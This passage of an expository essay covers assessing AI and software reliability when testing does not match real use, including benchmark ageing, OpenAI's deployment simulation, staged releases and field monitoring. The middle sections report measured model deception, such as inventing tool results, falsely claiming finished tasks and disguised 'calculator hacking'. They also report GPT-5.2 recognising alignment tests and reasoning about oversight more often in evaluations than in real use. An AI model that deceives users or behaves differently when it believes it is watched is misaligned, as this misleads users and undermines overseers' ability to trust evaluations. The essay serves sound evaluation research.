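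Zhao's example is a customer-support chatbot that handles billing disputes. The company accepts it only if it is 95% confident that the probability of a serious failure in one conversation is below 2.5%. By the zero-failure formula, 119 independent conversations without a serious failure would be enough. Making those conversations a random sample of the disputes that the company's customers will bring is harder than running them. The company also has to reassess the chatbot if its instructions, documents or filters change.

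### One model, two reading tests

Zhao illustrates the effect of the task mix with results from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice questions from high-school reading exams. If a share w of a user's tasks resemble RACE-H and the rest resemble BoolQ, the failure rate is

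w × 44.8% + (1 − w) × 9.1%.

The table applies the formula to the three values of w tested in the paper, for GPT-4o, which scored 90%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 84%.

| Share of tasks like RACE-H | GPT-4o failure rate | Claude Sonnet 4.5 failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 51.7% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

GPT-4o's failure rate more than triples from the first row to the last, although the model and its scores stay the same. The difference grows if a user needs several correct answers in a row. GPT-4o would get all ten of ten independent tasks right about 26% of the time with the first mix and 0.5% with the last. The ranking of the two models also depends on the mix, because GPT-4o is better if fewer than about 3% of tasks resemble RACE-H.

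The mix in the middle row comes from the relative sizes of the two tests. Anyone who pools all the questions and reports one accuracy figure is using that mix, whether or not any user's questions match it. Zhao points out that all three mixes were illustrative and that nobody had measured them.

The 55.2% figure may be wrong. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the same model, scored 82% on RACE-H. The paper's discussion also ranks GPT-4o second among four models on that test, but its table of scores ranks it last. The arithmetic still applies to any model that does much better on one kind of task than another.

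A company could try to estimate its own mix of uses with Musa's procedure of working down from customers to tasks. The list would be enormous for a general-purpose chatbot, because people differ in language, expertise, the documents they attach and what they have already said in the conversation.

### How evaluations age

Even a representative test becomes less representative over time. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured how quickly this happens by running 19 openly available models on 12 datasets with dated examples, such as patents, court decisions and medical abstracts. Six of the 19 were other models in the set with a reasoning mode switched on.

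One study used each model's score on examples from one period to predict its score on examples from a later period. The longer the gap between the periods, the larger the error, across all gaps from one year to eight. The models didn't change, so the larger errors came from changes in the examples.

Developers often combine examples from many years into a single score, which hides changes in accuracy over time. Suppose a model scores 90%, 88%, 86%, 84% and 82% on examples from five successive years, then 80% on examples from the sixth. As an estimate of the sixth year's score, the five-year average of 86% is 6 points too high, while the fifth year's score is only 2 points too high. In the experiments, using the latest score instead of the average of all past scores cut the typical error by about a third for yearly scores and about a fifth for monthly scores.

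The effect was larger for LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems that grows over time. The error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled when the evaluation was twelve months old instead of one, and using the latest month's score as the prediction was 45% more accurate than using the average of all earlier months.

A developer can't correct for a test's age by lowering its scores by a standard amount, because scores don't always fall on newer material. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did better on more recent news questions but worse at matching citations to recent scientific papers.

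Recent scores help less in choosing between models than in predicting how well a single model will do. At monthly intervals, picking the model with the best latest score worked no better than picking the one with the best average. All the models shared much of the error, so removing that shared part didn't change their ranking.

Thomas and colleagues use a later part of the same dataset as "the future," which isolates one cause of mismatch, the passage of time. A patent office that uses a model to classify new applications faces a similar situation. Most users' requests also differ from a benchmark's in other ways, and they may change faster or more slowly.

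### Replaying past conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot can use recent conversations instead of a benchmark. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, did this to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They call the method deployment simulation:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
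3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count how often each known kind occurs.
5. After release, make the same counts on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The sample is an operational profile that nobody has to write down, and each message comes with the conversation that led up to it.

The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mainly kinds of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

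Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies before and after release. Using the same grader makes the comparison fair, but it can hide the grader's mistakes. If the grader missed half the harassment in both sets of replies, the forecast could match the outcome perfectly while both rates were half the true one.

The sample of conversations also left out business accounts, programs that use the model through OpenAI's developer interface, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The results are averages for the remaining ChatGPT users, so a company with a billing chatbot couldn't use them to estimate how often its own chatbot fails.

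### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Before seeing the results, the researchers publicly registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4. The first was that the simulation would predict its misbehaviour rates better than assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. The second was that the simulation would be more accurate than forecasts based on OpenAI's difficult prompts. The researchers converted scores on those prompts into rates using the relationship between scores and real rates for three earlier models. The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

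The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic, which changed the forecasts, and filed a second set on 20 April, a day before any of them looked at the outcomes. The main results use the second set. Nobody could have adjusted it to fit the outcomes, but it wasn't available when OpenAI decided to release the model.

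The table compares some of the forecasts with what happened, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
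| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The study's most accurate prediction was for false claims about tools (first row), which more than tripled. The simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. The least accurate was for calculator hacking (last row), in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

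Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that rates would stay the same. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Its success on false claims about tools almost cancelled out its failure on untrue facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining gap.

Two other summaries of the results look more impressive than they are. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some categories are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that rates don't change. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), an account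 for a wider audience, gives the median error as 1.5-fold, but assuming unchanged rates for GPT-5.4 gives about the same median error.

The simulation's forecasts were closer than those from the difficult prompts in six of the nine categories that both methods covered, and its average score was better (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation of their second hypothesis, because they had corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. One correction improved the forecasts from the difficult prompts. The other fixed a GPT-5.2 rate for untrue facts, mistyped as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the assumption of unchanged rates look worse than it was. With the original forecasts of 6 March, the simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

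### Predicting the direction of change

Before a release, developers may care most about which problems will get worse. The researchers tested how well the simulation and the difficult prompts predicted whether rates would rise or fall, using 27 changes across three successive releases and nine categories of disallowed content. The simulation got the direction right for 20 changes and the difficult prompts for 16. Among the 13 changes where the real rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right for 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts for 7 (54%).

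Difficult prompts can mislead about whether a new model is more likely to help with violent wrongdoing. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on these prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, which suggested that the newer model was more dangerous. But in real use, the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of this change.

One category, extremism, accounts for part of the gap between 92% and 54%. No model failed on any of the difficult prompts about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change, and the researchers counted this as wrong for all three large changes in that category. In the ten other large changes, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. Nine of the 13 large changes come from the two earlier releases, for which the researchers ran the simulation after the outcomes were known.

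The researchers report that the simulation was more accurate than assuming unchanged rates in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But developers can't know before release which categories those will be, and selecting them guarantees that the assumption does badly. In the other nine categories, the simulation was closer only three times. A developer who sees a large predicted change has good reason to investigate it, but the study doesn't show how often such a warning would be false.

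### Changed conversations or an unrealistic test environment

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the new model behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these errors with one extra run. After release, they took real conversations with GPT-5.4, cut them in the same way and had GPT-5.4 rewrite the next reply in the simulation. The model and the mix of conversations were then the same as in real use, so any difference in rates had to come from the test environment. They then measured the error due to changed conversations by comparing this run with the original forecast, which used conversations with GPT-5.2.

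The total error is the product of the two:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / extra run) × (extra run / real rate).

Suppose a behaviour occurs 40 times in 100,000 real replies, 10 times in the extra run and 8 times in the forecast. The environment lowers the rate by a factor of 4 and the older conversations lower it by a further factor of 1.25, so the forecast is five times too low. If the forecast had been 20 instead, the two errors would have partly cancelled, and the forecast would have been only two times too low.

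Differences between the test environment and real use caused most of the largest errors. The researchers calculate that with a perfectly realistic test environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The estimate for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight.

The researchers suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since dealt with this. Such a difference affects every reply and could matter especially for a behaviour that depends on how the web browser works. Conversations probably changed less, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive models in the same product, released a few months apart. A release that changed what people could do with the product might reverse the result.

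The choice of weeks matters even without a new release. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may have caused some of this weekly variation. The variation suggests, as does the work of Thomas and colleagues, that the most recent conversations make the best sample.

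Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent may edit files and contact other systems hundreds of times in one task, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had a second language model imitate the systems' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services. They then tested whether another model could tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

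OpenAI used both kinds of simulation before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but warned that the method was still experimental and sometimes had significant biases. By July, OpenAI had included a section on forecasts from deployment simulation in the GPT-5.6 system card.

### Searching for new kinds of misbehaviour

The simulation can also reveal problems that nobody thought to count. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of simulated replies would have revealed it before release. This is limited evidence that the search would find other problems, because calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in these ChatGPT releases. The simulation also later predicted its rate less accurately than that of any other behaviour, so a method that finds a problem may not be able to predict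 how common it will be.

The third hypothesis concerned new kinds of misbehaviour in real use. A search of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found none. The researchers assumed that the search would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. A kind that occurred in 2.86 of every 100,000 replies would be expected to appear about 20 times in the sample, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Under these assumptions, the researchers can be 95% confident that no new kind is that common.

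That limit applies to each kind of failure separately, so ten new kinds could each fall just below it and together affect nearly 29 in 100,000 replies. The missing mass is the combined probability of all unseen kinds, but a Good–Turing estimate of it would need a search that could detect a kind of failure from a single example.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, even on tasks that users often set. Williams and colleagues tested how recognisable evaluations are by having separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of the model's work as real use or evaluation. The copies classified 98.9–100% of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. According to OpenAI, they classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests.

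The copies mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations they misclassified came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

Suppose the model's behaviour depends entirely on whether a task looks like a test. There are then two classes of demand, and traditional evaluations cover one of them very badly. If 10,000 evaluation runs produce no failures, the usual 95% bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. But if 98.9% of the runs look like tests, only 110 look like real use, while 94.6% of real conversations do. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula for changed frequencies then gives

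(0.946 / 110) × 3.0 = 2.6%,

which is 86 times as high. If every run looks like a test, the evaluations provide no evidence about the other class and the bound is about 95%.

A model's ability to identify tests when asked represents a worst case, because the model may not think about whether it is being tested while working. Recognising a mathematics exam is also unlikely to make it better at mathematics. The risk is greater when the test is about honesty or obedience. In 1.2–26.8% of runs in evaluations of that kind, GPT-5.2 explicitly noted in its written reasoning that its alignment was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about oversight more generally in 62–76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. A monitoring model also judged that such thoughts influenced GPT-5.2's decisions more often in these evaluations than in simulated conversations.

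Simulated conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three measures. This strongly supports replaying real conversations, whether or not the simulation predicts rates better than last month's figures do.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting the collectors publish their chats. For each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the researchers replaced the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with a new one from that model.

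Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use WildChat to distinguish common problems from rare ones, but would often be wrong about which model would misbehave less.

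Such old conversations did surprisingly well, given that the people who wrote them were using much weaker models. This may be partly because errors from the test environment affect both sets of forecasts, so the conversations make less difference. WildChat also consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may be less useful for predicting how people will use another company's model.

OpenAI doesn't publish its models' full reasoning, which also makes auditing harder. To recognise some kinds of deception, a grader has to see that the model knew its answer was false. Without the reasoning, the average error for categories such as deception rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, although this difference could be due to chance.

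### Rare failures and new abilities

Replaying conversations can reveal only failures common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing it. Across hundreds of millions of conversations, it would happen dozens of times.

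Importance sampling could help if developers know roughly which conversations are likely to lead to failures. For severe but rare failures, OpenAI still relies on deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

More replays don't help with requests that people make only because of the new model's abilities. Suppose a new model can book flights and the old one couldn't. A few users may have asked the old model to book one, and the simulation would include those requests. But it wouldn't include a follow-up request to cancel the flight the new model had just booked. That request has zero probability in the old conversations, so, by the mixture argument, no number of replays can show how often users will make it or how often the model will handle it badly.

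## Checking the match after release

Once the model that books flights is in use, some people will ask it to cancel one, and its developers can count those requests instead of guessing how common they are. Data from real use come from the deployment distribution, so they can reveal mismatches that testing can't. But by then users may already have run into the failures.

### Counting demands of new types

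In the running example, ten types appeared exactly once in 100,000 tests, which gave an estimated missing mass of 1 in 10,000. Suppose the developers take a random sample of 10,000 field demands, sort them by the same rules as the tests, and count those whose type never appeared in testing. If the profiles match and the estimate is right, they should find about one, and the chance of finding ten or more is about 1 in 9 million. Finding ten would therefore be strong evidence of a mismatch.

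Uncertainty in the estimate weakens this test. With five types seen twice, the 95% interval for the missing mass had an upper limit of 1.9 in 10,000.

| Demands of new types among 10,000 | Chance if the missing mass is 1 in 10,000 | Chance if it is 1.9 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 63% | 85% |
| at least 4 | 1.9% | 13% |
| at least 10 | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 33,000 |

Four such demands would look suspicious to a developer who treats the estimate as exact, but not to one who allows for its error. Ten would be convincing evidence of a mismatch to both. Ten would not convince a developer who relies only on the guarantee that holds for every distribution, because it allows a missing mass of about 1.6%, or 160 demands in the sample.

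These chances also assume independent demands. If one customer sent all ten in an afternoon, they are closer to one surprise than to ten.

If the ten demands all belong to one type, the developers have probably found a single gap, which they can close by adding that type to the tests. If each belongs to a different type, the tests are probably missing other types too. Good–Turing reasoning also applies to the field sample, so ten types that appeared once in the field and never in the tests suggest that about 1 in 1,000 future demands (10/10,000) will be of yet another new type.

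The test often misses small mismatches. If the unseen types are twice as common in use as in testing, the sample has only a 14% chance of containing four or more demands from them. The test also doesn't detect changes in the proportions of types the testers have already seen.

### When nothing new appears

If n random field demands include no types unseen in testing, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the share of field demands that belong to such types. This limit covers both novel events and types the tests missed by chance, and it requires no assumption about how the tests relate to use.

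A sample of 10,000 demands with nothing new supports a limit of 3 in 10,000, which is three times the estimate from testing. The developers need 30,000 demands to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 from field data alone.

The limit applies only while use stays the same. If use changes by a total variation distance of 1 percentage point, a limit of 0.01% rises to 1.01%. A product that gets 100 demands a day takes 300 days to reach 30,000 demands, and its users may have changed by then.

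If a harmful event is expected once in ten million demands, 10,000 field demands have a 0.1% chance of including one. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million takes 30 million demands without the event. How long that takes depends on the size of the service. The last row uses a figure of 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025, cited in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026).

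| Demands a day | Average wait for the event | Time to collect 30 million demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27 years | 82 years |
| 1 million | 10 days | 30 days |
| 2.6 billion | 5.5 minutes | 17 minutes |

A small service will almost certainly change before it gathers enough evidence. A very large one gathers enough within an hour, but someone has to recognise the event, which happens about 260 times a day. Reviewers who read 10,000 random messages a day would take 1,000 days on average to see the first case, and by then the event would have happened about 260,000 times. Complaints might reveal an obvious harm much sooner.

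### Comparing logs from tests and use

Most large systems already keep logs of what they do. Syer, Shang and colleagues (2016), in *Continuous validation of performance test workloads*, developed a way to compare the logs from a test with those from the field:

1. Remove names, message texts and other details from each log line, leaving only the kind of event, such as "starts a chat".
2. Count each kind of event for every user, and for all users together in intervals of one, three and five minutes.
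3. Group similar sets of counts.
4. Find the groups in which significantly more than 90% of the members come from the field.
5. List the events that make those groups unusual.

In a toy example, a user called Dan transfers files in a chat program whose tests contain only messages. Dan's event counts form a separate group, distinguished by file transfers.

Syer and colleagues tried the method on six pairs of logs from a data-processing platform and a telecommunications system. On average, experts confirmed 92% of the flagged events as meaningful differences, compared with 61% for the usual practice of ranking events by the difference in their totals. One of the six comparisons counted as 100% for both methods because it had no differences to find.

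In one case, the telecommunications company had added new clients and wanted to know whether its old tests still suited them. The method flagged 28 events, and experts confirmed 26. The tests triggered 24 of these too rarely and the other two too often. Another case followed a crash in the field. Five events caused errors when a single user triggered them very often, and the replayed test contained too few of them. Ranking events by their totals identified none of the five, because 1,000 events from one user add as much to a total as ten from each of 100 users. After the analysts updated the test, it reproduced the problem.

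Nobody knows what share of the real differences the method finds, since measuring it would require a complete list of them. With equal numbers of records from tests and use, the 90% threshold requires a pattern to be over nine times as common in the field as in tests before the method flags it. The method can't detect features that write nothing to the log. It also mostly ignores the order of events, so it would probably miss the JetUML crash that occurred when users chose Undo first.

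### Updating the profile during operation

Developers can also keep correcting the operational profile as demands arrive. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, propose this for fleets of driverless cars. Each car counts how often it meets each class of driving input, and the manufacturer adds the counts together:

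new frequency = (old count + new count) / (all old counts + all new counts).

The manufacturer then recalculates the risk and runs more tests where needed. Suppose a class has passed 998 tests without a failure and makes up 1% of driving. By Laplace's formula, its expected failure rate is 1/1,000, so it adds 1 in 100,000 to the overall failure probability. If the class grows to 5% of driving, it adds 5 in 100,000, and passing 4,000 more tests without a failure brings that back to 1 in 100,000. These tests go to a class that is known to have grown, unlike extra tests run as insurance before release.

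Haensel and colleagues simulated a fleet moving between two cities with different street patterns and divided the inputs into 200 classes. While the cars stayed in the first city, the manufacturer needed almost no extra tests. The need rose as data from the second city arrived, then fell as the mix of inputs settled. A fixed number of extra tests eventually failed to keep the estimated risk below its limit, so the manufacturer would have to recalculate the number each time. The simulation doesn't show how well the method predicts real accidents.

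The formula responds slowly when the old record is long. Suppose a fleet has counted a million demands in City A, 1% of them at roundabouts, and moves to City B, where the share is 5%. After 100,000 demands there, the updated figure is only 1.4%. It reaches 4% after three million demands in City B. Separate counts for each city avoid this delay. Haensel and colleagues suggest that future work account for the age of the data.

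A class that nobody has encountered has a count of zero, so the formula assigns it a probability of zero. To allow for such classes, the manufacturer would have to calculate a Good–Turing estimate from the field counts, and would also need a way to detect inputs that fit no existing class.

### Testing inside deployed systems

Engineers can trigger some conditions themselves instead of waiting for users to do so. *A Survey of Field-based Testing Techniques*, by Bertolino, Braione and colleagues, reviews 79 studies and distinguishes three approaches. Online testing runs tests on the system that is serving users. Offline testing runs them on a separate copy in the same environment. Ex-vivo testing brings field data to the developers' environment, as OpenAI did when it replayed conversations.

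Online tests are the most realistic because they use the real hardware, settings and network, but they can disturb real users. *Test Plan Generation for Live Testing of Cloud Services* (2025) calls this interference the main challenge of live testing.

Meta's tests of changes to its recommendation system show both the benefit and the danger of replaying real requests. Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *FIRE*. Meta records a small random sample of real requests and replays them on two copies of one service, one running the current version and the other the changed version. No user depends on either copy, but the copies send some calls to other services that are handling live traffic.

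In one case, the replay exposed a hidden fault in a live ranking service. When a request timed out, a background task could keep running and try to use memory the program had already released. Ordinary traffic rarely triggered the fault, but replaying ordinary requests changed their timing, which triggered it repeatedly and crashed live servers. In another case, a changed version sent badly formed data to a shared service and disabled some of its machines until engineers restarted them.

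Meta now sends replayed calls to isolated copies of other services where it can. Over 90 days, programs in the isolated ranking copies crashed or stopped abnormally more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the programs serving users. Many were repeats of the same crash, so there were far fewer distinct faults. Where copies are impractical, Meta restricts the calls to a few machines and monitors the shared services. Over three months, the monitors cancelled about 5% of experiments on one service. They typically took one or two minutes to act after detecting a problem, which is too slow to stop a single request that disables a machine at once.

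Replay can also miss failures, partly because it doesn't reproduce whole user sessions or the full number of simultaneous requests. Meta records between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 14,800 eligible requests and usually replays those from the last one to four hours. At the lower rate, a type of request that occurs once in ten million would enter the sample about once per trillion requests.

Tests in the field can also find chips that passed the factory's checks but sometimes produce wrong results without any error message. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) points out that operators can test chips in service for far longer than the factory could.

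### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of machines or users, watches for problems and expands if it finds none. If the stage handles n demands without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. If the stage received 1% of all demands, the full release would handle 100n demands in the same length of time and could produce up to 300 failures.

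Small stages are also poor at detecting modest changes in quality. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) calculates that if an old and a new machine-learning model handle the same 600 cases with known answers, a company has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy as small as 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on how often only one of the models is right. Detecting a 1-point difference requires thousands of cases. These figures are based on a 16% chance of a false alarm, and lowering it to the usual 5% would roughly double the number of cases needed.

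Large companies automate the decision to continue a release. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares updated machines with unchanged ones, so that daily traffic cycles don't look like faults. If a check fails, most releases return to the previous version automatically. False alarms led engineers to stop investigating failed checks, so Meta spent a year improving the checks and cut the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%.

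Checks that rarely raise false alarms can still miss many faults. Performance alerts at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, are right 99.2% of the time but detect only 57.7% of the real problems, according to *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026).

Microsoft has reported better results from its cloud service, Azure. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitoring system that caught 155 critical failures over eight months during updates to the software that runs customers' virtual machines. Its alarms were right 92.4% of the time, and no bad update to that software caused a major outage. The paper reports this as 100% recall, but that figure covers only high-impact outages.

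A pre-release channel can give even earlier warning. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes one in which a reviewer's average rating of an AI agent fell from 8.5 out of 10 in mid-May to 2.9 at the end of June. In June the developers started changing how the agent reconnected, but the rating had begun to fall before that and kept falling while they worked. Ratings in the released product stayed flat because the decline never reached it. But almost all the pre-release scores came from one person, so they don't show how users in general would have reacted.

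Some faults appear only after a stage has ended. One fault at Azure emerged more than 32 hours after an update. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) explains that a program that fails to release memory may crash some devices within minutes and others after hours. A mid-month stage will also miss anything people do only at the end of the month.

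A staged release may not run the faulty code at all. A Google report that Willison (2025) quotes describes a cloud outage on 12 June 2025. Google had released the code one region at a time from 29 May, but the faulty part couldn't run until someone made a particular change to the service's policies, so the failure didn't appear during the release. That change came two weeks later. The system copied the new policy data around the world almost instantly instead of in stages, according to the fuller version of the report that Ventrata, a Google customer, published.

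Early users may also differ from later ones. Suppose a fault affects screen reader users, who make up 1% of all users but only 0.05% of the enthusiasts who volunteer for new versions, a frequency ratio of 20. The chance that a group of 1,000 includes no screen reader users is 61% if they are volunteers, but about 1 in 23,000 if they are chosen randomly from all users. Random selection therefore removes this bias, but a small stage still can't reproduce problems that arise only at large scale, such as the queue of requests in Waymo's blackout.

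### Failures that nobody records

All these checks depend on a person or program noticing failures. Potts and Sudhof used an AI model to label 100,000 English conversations from the WildChat collection. The model found failures in 63% of them. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong, for example because they accepted a false answer or left. Another 12% were clearly visible, and the rest were mixed.

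A second AI model agreed with 94% of the labels, but this agreement is weaker evidence because both models worked from the same summary of warning signs rather than from the conversations. When newer models answered 2,000 of the single-question prompts, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible.

If a company records only a share d of its failures, n conversations with no recorded failures support an upper limit of 3/(d × n) on the failure rate. If d is 12%, the limit is 25/n, so 10,000 such conversations support a limit of 0.25%, instead of the 0.03% they would support if every failure were recorded. For the harmful event expected once in ten million demands, the company would need 250 million demands with no recorded failures instead of 30 million.

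Automated review can find some invisible failures, but when the failures are rare, false alarms can far outnumber them. Suppose a checker catches every harmful message and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. At 2.6 billion messages a day, it would flag 2.6 million harmless messages along with the 260 harmful ones.

### Restricting use to tested conditions

A company can limit what users are able to do instead of testing everything they might do. For example, the makers of driverless vehicles define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. If the domain excludes snowy roads, the makers don't need evidence about how the vehicle drives itself on them.

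This works best when software can enforce the limit directly. A car can compare its position with a map of permitted roads before it accepts a trip. JetUML's developers could have disabled Undo until there was something to undo. A company can stop a billing chatbot from issuing refunds by giving it no access to the payment system.

Other limits require judgement. A self-driving car must detect when rain has become too heavy, and a chatbot must detect when a question about a bill has turned into a request for legal advice. If the system misses the change, it keeps operating in conditions where nobody has tested it. The people in charge can miss the change too, as engineers did when they reused Ariane 4's guidance software on Ariane 5.

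Suppose a monitor catches a share d of novel demands and the system then refuses them or stops safely. The limit on untested demands that the system still accepts becomes

M × P(U) + (1 − d) × ε.

With M = 10, a missing mass of 1 in 10,000 and novel events making up 1% of demands, the limit is 1.1% without a monitor. A monitor that catches 95% of novel events lowers the limit to 0.15%, and one that catches only half lowers it to 0.6%.

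Such a monitor will also wrongly stop the system on some familiar demands. If it does so on 2% of them, about two-thirds of all stops are false alarms. Operators may then make it less sensitive, which lowers d. Stopping isn't always safe either. A car caught in a sudden storm still has to reach a place to park, so its makers need to test how it responds when conditions move outside the permitted range, as well as how it drives within that range.

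The detection rate also depends on which unfamiliar conditions engineers thought to include when they measured it. A monitor that recognises 95% of test scenes with fog or snow may miss smoke from a wildfire, which obscures the road in a different way. To estimate d for real use, the company needs a sample of demands from outside the permitted conditions, including some that the monitor failed to flag. It can find these missed demands only by checking a random sample of those that the monitor let through.
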